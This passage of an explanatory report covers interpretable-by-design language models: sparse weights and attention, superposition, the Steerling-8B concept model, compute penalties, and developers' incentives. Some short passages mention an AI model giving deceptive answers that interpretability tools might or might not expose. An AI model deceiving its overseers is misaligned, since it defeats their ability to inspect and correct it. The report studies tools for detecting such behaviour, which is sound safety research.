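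Constraining a network won't necessarily make it perform worse. The best constrained network can't be better than the best unconstrained one, because unconstrained training could have produced any constrained network too. But training rarely finds the best network, and a constraint may steer it towards a good one.

Convolution, which Sutton mentions as one of the few notions that vision networks still built in, is an example. A convolution slides one small grid of weights across an image, so each neuron sees only a small patch and all the neurons share the same weights. Full connections between two layers of 224 by 224 neurons would need about 2.5 billion weights, while a convolution with a three-by-three grid needs nine. A fully connected network could represent the same function, but in practice it does worse on images. (Transformers, which assume less about images, have since caught up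 with convolutional networks when they have enough data, much as Sutton's lesson would predict.)

Designers chose convolution because it worked, not to make networks readable. But Jermyn and colleagues found that some toy networks were readable and others were not, at the same accuracy. This suggests that a constraint added for readability can also leave accuracy nearly unchanged, at least on a small scale.

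### Human concepts and a limit on connections

Sutton's lesson applies much more to some constraints than to others. Suppose a strict concept bottleneck model has to compute its answer from twenty yes-or-no concepts that people have chosen. It can divide its inputs into at most 2²⁰ groups, or about a million, and must give the same answer to everything in a group. More computation will help it recognise the twenty concepts more reliably, but to draw finer distinctions it needs another concept, which someone has to think of and label examples for. Raising the model's limit therefore takes human effort rather than computation, which is the situation Sutton described.

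Now consider a network in which only the number of connections is limited. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, and each neuron may keep ten connections. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten inputs out of 1,000. Training, not the designer, determines which ten each neuron uses and what the neuron represents. With more computation, developers can widen the layer to 10,000 neurons with ten connections each, without labeling anything. This constraint leaves the content to learning, as Sutton recommended, and his historical cases provide little evidence against it.

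A constraint that leaves every concept to learning may still make poor use of computation. Gao, Meng and colleagues report that weight-sparse models, in which most weights are zero, are often inefficient on current hardware and difficult to scale. The chips that train networks are fastest at multiplying full grids of numbers, and unless they can skip the zeros, multiplying by zero takes as long as any other multiplication.

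Some general constraints also restrict what a model can compute at all. A generalized additive model applies a separate function to each input and adds up the results:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Anyone can plot these functions and see exactly what each input contributes. But the model cannot learn that "not" reverses the word after it. Suppose "good" and "not bad" should each score 1, while "bad" and "not good" should each score −1. Each pair of phrases contains one "good", one "bad" and one "not", so an additive model must give both pairs the same total, but the correct totals are 2 and −2. More computation will not fix this. Designers can add a function for each pair of inputs, but 1,000 inputs make 499,500 pairs.

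Other designs avoid this limit but still have trouble. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network puts a learned curve on every connection, so people can plot each one, and in principle it can represent very complicated functions. Gao, Meng and colleagues cite a 2025 assessment which found that these networks often need much more computation than ordinary ones, train less stably and perform worse as the model or the number of inputs grows. The disadvantage seems to grow with size even though the design imposes no human concepts on the network. A constraint therefore has to be general and also keep working as the model gets bigger.

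The constraints least vulnerable to Sutton's lesson also provide less transparency than the others. People still have to interpret a sparse network, for example, whereas a concept bottleneck model comes with labeled concepts.

Codebook Features, a 2024 design, lies somewhere in between. It approximates each of a network's hidden states by combining a few vectors from a list that the network learns without human labels. Researchers then have a finite list to interpret, and a larger model could have a longer one. But the developers tried Codebook Features only on fairly small language models. In 2026, Gao, Meng and colleagues noted that researchers had evaluated most such designs only at small or moderate scale. Those experiments can measure how much performance a design loses, but they can't show whether the loss will grow in larger models.

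### What a model might lose along with superposition

Reducing superposition can lower a network's performance even if the designer lets the network learn all its concepts. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, give a reason to think the loss could be serious. They trained toy networks to compress up to 10,240 features into a much narrower layer and then recover them. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights a little at every training step. With enough weight decay, a network represented roughly the most frequent features and ignored the rest. When they changed weight decay to push every feature's vector towards length 1, the network represented all the features and let them overlap.

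In the first case, the network makes an error whenever an ignored feature turns up. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, where α is greater than 1, and the number of features is much larger than m, the width of the layer. If the network represents only the top m features, the frequencies of all the others add up to an amount proportional to

1/m^(α − 1)

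In the second case, errors come from the overlaps. If there are ν vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, at least one pair must have an overlap (a dot product, ignoring its sign) of no less than

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

With three features in two dimensions, the bound is 1/2, which is the overlap between spokes 120 degrees apart. When there are far more features than dimensions, the bound approaches 1/√m. The error depends on the square of the overlap, so it should fall in proportion to 1/m. In Liu and colleagues' networks, the error fell this way for a wide range of feature frequencies. When the frequencies dropped off steeply, with α above about 1.5, the error fell faster.

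The two formulas give very different widths for the same reduction in error. In one of the tested cases, α was 1.2. A network with strong superposition then needs twice the width to halve its error, while one without superposition needs 2⁵, or 32, times the width. To halve the error again, the first network has to be 4 times its original width and the second 1,024 times. If language models worked like this, removing superposition at a fixed width would put a model at a disadvantage that grows as models improve.

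Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They examined each model's last matrix, which turns activations into a score for every word or piece of a word. The average squared overlap between the matrix's vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the predicted 1/m. Liu and colleagues suggested that developers should encourage superposition, which most designers of readable networks want to reduce, so that smaller models could match larger ones.

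The match is suggestive, but all of these language models had strong superposition, so the comparison with weak superposition comes only from the toy networks. Liu and colleagues also treated each entry in a model's vocabulary as a single feature and looked for overlaps in only one matrix. They mention an earlier theory that also predicts a loss proportional to 1/m, although it assumes a model has more capacity than it needs, which probably isn't true of language models.

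Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They found no general result showing that superposition helps networks generalize, learn from fewer examples, or get by with fewer parameters or less arithmetic. Even the evidence that trained language models use superposition is less direct than one might expect. In one study they describe, individual neurons in early layers responded to a compound word and also to unrelated phrases, but the sum of three neurons picked out the compound word almost perfectly. Superposition would produce this pattern, but the study did not try to show that the model had more features than neurons.

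Shi and colleagues also insist that anyone who claims a benefit for superposition should specify which resource it saves. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, it saves width, but that saving does not necessarily extend to parameters. Suppose a layer has to compute d′ new features, each present when two particular input features are both present. Shi and colleagues show that if an architecture can produce these outputs in every possible order, its weights must, in the worst case, hold at least on the order of d′ log d′ bits, however many features share a neuron.

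A completely readable layer could do this job with one neuron per new feature and two nonzero weights per neuron. Recording which two of d inputs a neuron uses takes about 2 log₂ d bits, so a layer of d′ neurons needs about 2d′ log₂ d bits. If there are about as many inputs as outputs, this grows at the same rate as the lower bound. For a task like this one, superposition can save many neurons, but it can reduce the information in the weights by at most a constant factor.

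With a million inputs and a million outputs, the readable layer needs a million neurons, while the same bound allows a dense layer with only thousands. The penalty for transparency then depends largely on whether anyone can store and run a very wide, sparse network efficiently. Elhage and colleagues had the same hope in 2022, when they imagined networks in which only the active neurons use computation. The calculation covers simple logical tasks, and a language model may be doing something that doesn't break up so neatly. But it does show that a transparent network that performs worse than a dense one of the same width need not perform worse when both use the same amount of memory and computation.

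### What developers would pay for

Developers might accept some remaining loss of performance if they had a reason to. Elhage and colleagues doubted that companies would accept SoLU's original penalty, but they were thinking of companies that gained nothing commercially from readable neurons.

Liability could change that. If developers had to pay for harm that an inspection would have revealed, they would have reason to build a transparent model whenever it lost them less money than it saved in damages. Hospitals and courts could have a similar effect as buyers, because they may need to know why a model gave its answer. Regulation could go further, because a rule that binds every developer in a market removes the fear of losing to a less careful rival, though it would not stop rivals in other countries.

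These incentives would favour transparent design only if customers and regulators asked for explanations that describe the model's own computation. If they ask for just any explanation, a developer can attach a post-hoc method to an ordinary model and avoid the tax. But it is hard to check whether an explanation describes the model's own computation. Gao, Meng and colleagues point out that researchers have no widely accepted measure of interpretability. The usual substitutes, such as how sparse or modular a network is, do not reliably track whether people can understand it, so a regulator would struggle to write a standard.

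A developer with a big enough lead could also accept a less competitive model without outside pressure. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* suggests that the largest AI coalition might be able to stick with microscope AI for quite some time if it had very good interpretability tools and a strong lead over the next largest coalition.

If the price of computation halves every two years, a developer with a two-year lead could build a readable model that needs twice as much computation as an opaque one and still match its nearest rival. If the lead were six months, the readable model could need only about 1.2 times as much. Even a modest increase in computation could therefore be too much in a close race.

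Many uses don't require the best model. A bank that screens loan applications or a company that filters spam may lose nothing by using a somewhat weaker model that its staff can inspect. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also denies that accuracy and interpretability generally conflict. But these points apply less to the models that worry safety researchers most, because the developers of those models usually compete on general ability.

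Reverse engineering would be needed even if only a few developers refused to give up performance for transparency. If nine out of ten developers switched to readable models and the tenth released the most capable model without any constraints, someone would still have to examine that one. Work on transparent designs could also help. The performance loss depends partly on what designers have managed to invent, and a smaller loss might persuade some developers who would have refused a larger one.

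## How much capability do transparent language models give up today?

The capability a language model gives up for transparency depends heavily on how much of the model becomes readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models in which people could trace some simple behaviours down to single connections. These models needed between 100 and 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability. Other researchers have reported far smaller losses, but they constrained only one part of the network and left the rest dense.

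### Training with few connections

Jermyn and colleagues had deleted connections at random before training, but Gao and colleagues used training to determine which connections to keep. They used the design of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, and trained on Python code written by larger models. After every training step, their algorithm keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero.

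Suppose the algorithm can keep two weights out of four, and a training step leaves them at 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. It sets the last two to zero. If the next step changes the four weights by −0.1, +0.2, 0 and +0.4, they become 0.8, −0.3, 0 and 0.4. The algorithm now sets the second weight to zero and keeps the fourth, which it had removed a step earlier. The set of active connections can therefore keep changing during training.

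The network starts out dense, and the share of weights that can be nonzero usually falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. Because the limit is on the number of nonzero weights, researchers can make a model wider without adding connections.

The constraint discourages superposition by making it harder to spread a concept out. The layers of a transformer communicate through a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), and each position in the list is called a channel. A neuron in a dense model reads from and writes to every channel, so the network can spread one concept over hundreds of channels without needing more connections. In a sparse model, a neuron has only a few connections and uses one for each channel it reads.

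Gao and colleagues also limited activations, but only mildly, letting a quarter of them be nonzero. They found that a stricter limit worsened the tradeoff between ability and readability. They kept one part dense, a table that predicts the next token from the current one alone. The table is easy to read because each entry only records how much one token raises the score of another, and it stores common token pairs so that the sparse weights don't have to.

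### Circuits for twenty tasks

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks to find out whether the models were easier to understand. Each task is a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, and in a third, determine whether a list is nested inside another list.

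For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. Each node in a circuit is a single neuron, or a single channel at the point where a layer reads from it or writes to it, and each edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. An algorithm learned an on-off switch for every node, and was penalised for errors on the task and for each node it left on.

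Gao and colleagues switched a node off by freezing it at its average value over the training data, rather than setting it to zero. This method, called mean ablation, removes any information the node carried about the current input. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model with the same loss on its training data. Freezing only the nodes in a circuit made the model much worse at the task, so the circuits were largely necessary as well as sufficient.

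Mean ablation is a fairly lenient test. Suppose a node outside the circuit is 0 on half of all inputs and 2 on the other half. Mean ablation holds it at 1. A stricter method, causal scrubbing, would give it the value it takes on some other input, so it would vary randomly between 0 and 2. If the circuit depends on this node, the random values will hurt its performance, but a constant 1 may not. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, and that in early experiments even this replacement step was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more readable than it is, because an unnatural average should hurt a circuit more often than help it. That seems plausible for circuits this small, but a safety guarantee would need the stricter test.

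### How a sparse model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to draw in full, with 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. When the model reads an opening quotation mark, two neurons in its first feedforward layer respond. One of them detects quotation marks of either kind. The other tells them apart, since it is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
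2. Later, when the string is about to end, an attention head has to find the opening mark. An attention head compares a number from the current token, the query, with a number from each earlier token, the key, and reads most from the tokens where the product of the two is largest. Here the query is always positive, and the key comes from the neuron that detects quotation marks.
3. What the head copies from a token is its value, and here the value comes from the neuron that tells the two marks apart. So the head copies a positive number if the string opened with a double mark and a negative number if it opened with a single one.
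4. A positive number raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative number raises the score of a single one.

An example with invented numbers shows why the tokens in between have little effect on what the head copies. Suppose the query is 1, the opening mark has a key of 6, and ten other tokens have keys of 0. The head gives the opening mark a share of e⁶ / (e⁶ + 10), or about 98 per cent. If a double quotation mark has a value of +1, a single quotation mark has a value of −1, and the other tokens have values of 0, the head copies about 0.98 for a double mark and −0.98 for a single one.

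The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that someone could find such a circuit by following the connections, without knowing in advance which task to look for. But some of the circuit's nodes have different meanings in different parts of the training data.

Their circuit for nested lists allowed a better test of whether they had understood anything. One part detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. If the average is above a threshold, the model closes two lists at once. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list of ten tokens with one opening bracket gives 0.1, and a nested one with two gives 0.2, so the model gets both right. But an extra opening bracket in a comment before the flat list raises its average to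 2/11, or about 0.18, and the model should mistake the list for a nested one. And if the nested list is twenty tokens long, the average falls to 0.1, so the model should mistake it for a flat one.

Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit, and the full model made them. (The numbers above are only an illustration.) These successful predictions are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size, because an explanation made up to fit the data would be unlikely to predict new mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that people can learn something about dense models from sparse ones.

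The researchers worked out by hand the three circuits that looked simplest, and each took about a day. Even so, they only partly explained how the model keeps track of a variable's type. The main parts of the list circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts they left out for simplicity had another 1,217. The researchers doubted anyone could trace that circuit without already knowing the task.

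*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, estimates how much of a weight-sparse model people can understand without choosing a task first. It uses a language model to write a short account of when a given weight matters, then tests the account on text that was not used to write it. By this test, between 17 and 35 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models were interpretable, compared with 5 to 9 per cent in two dense ones. Sparsity therefore helps, but the method found no adequate account for at least 65 per cent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, and an account of when a weight matters does not fully explain what it does.

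### Why sparse networks are so expensive

The calculation by Shi and colleagues left open whether anyone could run a very wide, sparse network efficiently. Gao and colleagues explain in an appendix why today's chips can't, and why they doubt that future chips will be able to.

Nvidia's H100, a chip for training AI, does most of its arithmetic in tensor cores, which multiply blocks of numbers. They perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The chip copies a block from its main memory to a small, fast memory and multiplies the whole block at once. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 weights has only about 33 nonzero weights among its 32,768 entries, but the chip moves and multiplies the zeros too.

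The alternative is to fetch the nonzero weights one by one and use the slower part of the chip. Gao and colleagues found that this is faster when fewer than 1 per cent of the weights are nonzero, but it starts with a sixteenfold disadvantage because it doesn't use the tensor cores. They think a chip designed for sparse networks wouldn't solve the problem either, because the wiring needed to carry any weight to any arithmetic circuit would take up space that a dense chip can fill with more arithmetic circuits. Existing chips have a shortcut for weights with two zeros in every group of four, but it can at most double the speed.

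Training is also hard to speed up with sparse weights. Each training step involves three large multiplications per layer: one to compute the layer's output, one to pass the error back to the previous layer, and one to work out how each weight should change. The first two use the weight matrix, so sparse weights could make them faster. The third multiplies activations by errors, and neither is sparse enough to help much. Since the three multiplications are about the same size, training would be at most three times faster even if the first two took no time. A larger speedup would require skipping most of the third, which Gao and colleagues think may be possible.

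Their own training did not use the faster routines for sparse matrices because their software was not suited to them. Many of the models' neurons also died during training, meaning they stopped doing anything. So part of the hundredfold to thousandfold penalty comes from methods that people can improve, and part from the way chips work.

### What a hundredfold penalty means in years

One way to get a feel for the penalty is to ask how long the whole field takes to increase its compute by the same factor. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the delay is

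years = ln(penalty) / ln(5)

which is about 2.9 years for a penalty of 100 and about 4.3 years for a penalty of 1,000. If a developer spent the compute of today's largest training run on a sparse model, the result would match a dense model trained with the compute of the largest runs three or four years ago.

This way of counting is generous, because compute grows fivefold a year partly through increased spending. A developer with a fixed budget would have to wait for computation to get cheaper. If its price halves every two years, as in the earlier example, offsetting a 100-fold penalty takes about 13 years and a 1,000-fold penalty about 20. The penalty also applies to running the model, so every answer would cost 100 to 1,000 times as much.

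These delays aren't reliable forecasts, because Gao and colleagues measured the penalty on small models trained only on Python. The penalty could be quite different for a large model, and their experiments give reasons to expect either a smaller or a larger one. When they made a model wider but kept the same number of nonzero weights, it became more capable and more readable. But they had trouble getting past tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability. Training on more data, which is how developers usually improve a model, generally made the circuits larger.

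The researchers do not expect their method to produce a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. In a forum post about the work, they say they mainly hope to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If dense and sparse models tend to solve problems in similar ways, people could learn from such a model what to look for in larger ones.

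### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse model directly to a dense one by training the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at every layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into sparse ones, and a decoder, which turns them back.

Even a translation that looks right might contain a small error that matters a great deal to later layers, so the researchers also ran hybrids of the two models during training. A hybrid runs one model up to some layer, crosses a bridge and continues in the other model. Training pushes its predictions towards those of the dense model.

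The researchers had already found a channel in the sparse model that records whether a string opened with a single or double quotation mark. In the first experiment, they gave a four-layer dense model a string that opened with a double mark. They worked out how the channel would differ for a single mark, translated the difference through a bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. This made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. They did the same with a channel that records whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the effect was weaker but in the intended direction.

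These experiments show that a direction that is easy to find in the sparse model can also control the dense one, but not that the dense model computes its answer with the same circuit. A bridge is, in effect, a sparse autoencoder whose entries have to be useful to a second model, so, like other sparse autoencoders, it may leave something out. Using a bridge also still requires the compute to train the sparse model.

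To reduce that disadvantage, Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model only on the inputs that matter most for safety, such as those involving deception or refusal. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) names two ways forward, training readable models more efficiently and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Work that began with designing transparent models may therefore prove most useful for reverse engineering.

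### Sparse attention after pretraining

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) avoided most of the loss of capability by starting from an already trained model. They also constrained only its attention layers, which move information between tokens.

In an ordinary attention head, every token receives at least a little information from every earlier one, because the softmax never gives a share of exactly zero. Draye and colleagues added a gate to each of these links. The gate between tokens i and j is open with probability

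sigmoid(qᵢ · kⱼ)

where qᵢ is the query of the token that receives the information and kⱼ is the key of the token that provides it. When a gate is closed, nothing passes. Further training then reduces the expected number of open gates, on the condition that the model's loss stays below a target. An automatic weighting enforces this condition. While the loss is below the target, the pressure to close gates increases, and when the loss rises above it, the pressure eases.

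The method left only 0.22 per cent of the links open in GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and 0.44 per cent in OLMo, an open model with 7 billion. On the 64-token texts used for GPT-2, a typical head keeps only a handful of links.

Draye and colleagues say the method doesn't reduce performance, which is almost true. They set the target loss at 3.50 for GPT-2, compared with an original loss of 3.48, and at 2.29 for OLMo, compared with 2.25. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss of ordinary language models was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.06. By that rule, the increase in OLMo's loss is about what would result from training it with a quarter less compute. This conversion is rough because the models and data differ, but the reduction is clearly tiny compared with a factor of 100.

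Fewer links also made circuits simpler. To explain 90 per cent of a model's preference for the right answer on a task, Draye and colleagues needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components than in the original model. A component in these circuits is a whole attention head or a whole feedforward layer, which may contain thousands of neurons, while in the OpenAI circuits it is one neuron or one channel. Comparing these figures with OpenAI's 16-fold reduction therefore can't show that sparse attention works better.

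A reader of the sparse OLMo can see which tokens exchange information, and usually which head is responsible. But the head still passes along a dense vector, with many features in superposition, and the feedforward layers are as hard to read as before. Draye and colleagues had to use transcoders, a post-hoc tool, to find out what the features were. Their method makes reverse engineering easier, at a model size and with a loss of capability that a developer might accept.

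### Steerling-8B

In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The company claims it is the first language model that can trace every token it generates back to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data. All the results below are the company's own.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens rather than to predict the next one. Most of it is an ordinary dense transformer, which turns the text into a list of numbers h. Normally, a final matrix would convert h straight into a score for every possible token. As Madsen and colleagues describe it, Steerling-8B first splits this list into three parts:

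h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for about 33,000 named concepts, u is a similar sum for about 100,000 concepts that the model learned on its own, and ε is the remainder. Because the final matrix is linear, a token's score is also the sum of three parts, and k's part is itself a sum of contributions from each named concept. If someone raises or lowers a concept's weight, they can calculate in advance how much its contribution will change.

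Guide Labs automated the choosing and labelling of concepts, which people had done for earlier concept bottlenecks. Language models tagged millions of documents and merged the tags into a library of concepts, and another model then labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text. In a small blind study, people rated the automatic names slightly higher than names other people had suggested (3.98 compared with 3.50 out of 5). This result supports the names in the library, but it doesn't show that the corresponding vectors in Steerling-8B represent the named concepts.

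Guide Labs rightly calls the split exact, but the leftover part, ε, is defined as h − k − u, so the three parts would add up to h even if k and u were meaningless. How much the concepts contribute to the model's output matters more. During training, Guide Labs sometimes removed ε so that the model could not rely on it. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that more than 84 per cent of the contribution to each token comes from the concepts.

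That figure includes the 100,000 concepts without names, which people would still have to interpret. It also adds up the sizes of the contributions and ignores their signs. Suppose the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the leftover part adds 2. By this measure, the concepts account for 10/12, or 83 per cent, of the total, even though they cancel out and the whole score of 2 comes from the leftover part, which nobody can interpret. Guide Labs has some evidence that this is not typical, because removing the leftover part had only a small effect on several benchmarks. That test also does not separate named concepts from unnamed ones.

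The company claims less in its technical report than it did at the release. In the release post, it referred to the training data that "drove the output". Madsen and colleagues explain that the model only finds training texts that it represents in a similar way. They say they do not claim that these texts caused the output, or that people can understand the whole model. They also acknowledge that a concept can carry hidden information. For example, a vector named "sports" might also encode gender, in which case the measurement of its effect on the output would be correct but its name would be misleading.

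A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the related concern that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts have no effect on its decisions. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the concepts feed directly into the scores. But the model computes them at the very end, after its dense layers have processed the text and may have settled what the answer will be. If Steerling-8B gave a deceptive answer, its concepts might show what the answer was about, or even that it was deceptive, but not how the dense layers arrived at it, which is what someone who reverse engineers a network wants to know.

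### What Steerling-8B costs

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the technical report, compares Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size that took 2 to 16 times as much compute to train. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven benchmarks, about 11 per cent below the other six models' average of 57.8. That gap is close to what the company claims. But OLMo 2, trained with about four times as much compute as Steerling-8B, scored 67.3.

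Guide Labs also claims that Steerling-8B is ahead of models trained with comparable compute, but its own table supports this only in part. Of the three models that took about twice as much compute, Steerling-8B beat LLaMA 2, which scored 48.2, and DeepSeek 7B, which scored 49.3, but not LLaDA 8B, which scored 61.8. Its lead over the first two comes entirely from one benchmark of school mathematics, where it scored 44.4 and they scored 13.1 and 17.4. Without that benchmark, Steerling-8B averages 52.9, below LLaMA 2 at 54.0 and DeepSeek 7B at 54.6. The final stage of Steerling-8B's training used extra mathematics and code, which may explain its lead in mathematics. Models from different developers also differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the concepts' effect on capability.

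Madsen and colleagues did a better experiment on smaller models. They trained ordinary models and diffusion models, each with and without the concepts, over a thousandfold range of compute. In the technical report, the models with concepts were catching up with the others as compute increased. For ordinary models, loss fell as compute to the power −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them. For diffusion models, the exponents were −0.053 without concepts and −0.072 with them. According to the company's summary, however, the models with concepts improved at the same rate as the others and stayed a small, constant distance behind.

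Madsen and colleagues suspect that this result, which favours Guide Labs, is partly an artefact. The library of concepts is the same size in every model, so it takes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and about 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. The smallest models perform unusually badly because the library takes up so much of them, which makes the improvement with size look steeper. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the penalty does not grow over this range, but it does little to establish how large the penalty is at 8 billion parameters.

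The company's forecast doesn't settle that either. From the small models, Madsen and colleagues predicted that Steerling-8B would reach a loss of 2.61, but it reached 2.72. At the rate they measured for diffusion models with concepts, closing that gap would take nearly 1.8 times as much compute.

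## How much say do interpretability researchers have over architecture?

Guide Labs could build 33,000 named concepts into Steerling-8B because it trained the model itself. Most interpretability researchers study models whose architecture someone else chose. Defenders of reverse engineering treat this lack of control as a separate reason for their approach, because even a readable design with few drawbacks doesn't help researchers who can't get a developer to adopt it.

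### How developers judge a change of architecture

Frontier developers publish little about their architectures and less about how they chose them. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted even the model's size. The SoLU paper is one of the more useful first-hand accounts, because Elhage and colleagues wanted companies to be able to adopt their activation function and tested it for what they thought a company would care about.

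"Softmax Linear Units" compares models mainly by the loss they reach for their size. It uses ordinary models of several sizes to estimate how big an ordinary model would have to be to match each SoLU model. In the paper's example, ordinary models with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters reach losses of 2.3 and 2.1, so a SoLU model with 1 billion parameters and a loss of 2.1 would perform like a model twice its size. Because an average loss can hide particular weaknesses, the paper also reports results on seven benchmarks. SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia, with no overall trend.

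A design also has to suit the hardware. Anthropic's larger models split each layer across several processors, so no single processor holds all of a layer's activations. Computing a softmax requires a total over the whole layer, which would have forced the processors to exchange data at every layer. Elhage and colleagues had each processor compute a softmax over its own neurons instead. In informal experiments, this made little difference to performance or readability.

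Developers also change architectures to make models cheaper to serve to users. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running the finished model takes about two. Serving a model has therefore used about as much computation as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it did in training. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 64 attention heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, which cuts the memory needed to store them for each conversation to an eighth of what separate sets would take. Sharing keys and values can make predictions slightly worse, so developers do accept some loss of quality when they can measure the gain.

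The largest training runs are also too expensive to repeat, so developers have reason to avoid anything they have tried only on small models. SoLU's results support this caution, since it improved readability much less in the largest model than in smaller ones.

Elhage and colleagues said they cared about performance because of costs like these. Anyone can make a readable model if performance doesn't matter, for instance by replacing the network with a linear regression. To make up for the performance lost in the original SoLU models, a company would have needed a model 1.4 to 2 times as big. With the same amount of training text, a $5 million run would have cost about $2 million to $5 million more, and every answer would have cost more too. The researchers thought that paying millions more for equal performance would be "a tough sell" to a company, even if the gain in interpretability were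 dramatic.

This was a prediction rather than a report of an actual refusal, but the people who made it were well placed to judge. Olah drafted the paper with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who also helped analyse the neurons. If the head of a company founded for AI safety expected companies to reject the trade-off, other developers would probably reject it.

It is much harder to know from outside how much weight a pretraining team gives to an interpretability researcher's request. The researcher is probably at a disadvantage, because everyone can measure the request's downside in loss or dollars, while its benefit has no agreed unit.

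### What outsiders can work on

Researchers outside the large companies cannot train a frontier model, whatever its architecture, but they can study models whose weights a developer has released. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* presents this access as an attraction of the field. Olah thought interpretability could keep researchers without much compute relevant when only a few laboratories could train the largest models. He also expected many easy discoveries because so few people had looked.

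A researcher with a small budget can more easily study a released model than train a new one, because studying it takes far less computation. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²² operations. Suppose the researcher instead takes a released model of that size and trains a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 entries on one layer, which has 4,096 channels. With a billion tokens of text, running the model takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations and training the autoencoder takes about 0.3 × 10¹⁹. The whole project takes roughly 2,500 times less computation than training the model, or about 400 times less with autoencoders for all 32 layers.

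When a developer releases a better model, outsiders can also apply the autoencoder method to it without asking permission. Someone with a better architecture has to train a competitive model to show that it works, or find a developer who will. Academics who want results that apply to current models therefore have good reason to choose reverse engineering, even if designing transparent models would be better for the field.

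Outsiders still depend on what developers release, and the weights of the most capable models are usually secret. OpenAI offered more access in November 2026, when it agreed to let four organisations assess its safety work from inside the company. They can receive model checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But researchers told Boise State Public Radio that the access was narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and one of them, Apollo Research, has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. The agreements give outsiders more to examine, but this is still far from a role in choosing a model's architecture.

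### Researchers inside the laboratories

Many interpretability researchers work for frontier AI developers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) estimated that the world had perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, with 17 of them, about a third, on Anthropic's own team.

That team had already received substantial support. Anthropic trained SoLU models with up to about 50 billion parameters, using infrastructure that most of its technical staff had helped to build. OpenAI later paid for its researchers to train sparse models that it did not expect to sell. Both companies were willing to fund readable models as research, but a readable production model is a much bigger request because the company's revenue depends on it.

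Anthropic took a step towards that in the same 2024 update, when Olah and Jermyn announced an experimental working group on more interpretable architectures. The group would belong to both the interpretability and pretraining teams and be smaller than the main interpretability teams. Olah and Jermyn thought investing in architecture early might save a lot of effort later, though they no longer believed SoLU had been the right approach to the problem it addressed.

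Their example of an unhelpful component was LayerNorm, which Anthropic's researchers had spent years trying to remove. LayerNorm divides all the activations by their standard deviation, so a feature that adds 1 to an activation has an effect of 1/2 when the standard deviation is 2, but 1/4 when it is 4. To work out what one feature does, a researcher has to know about all the others. Removing LayerNorm would hardly change the amount of arithmetic, but developers use it because it helps keep training stable. In a very expensive run, they may prefer to keep a component they know works.

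### A rule that keeps reasoning readable

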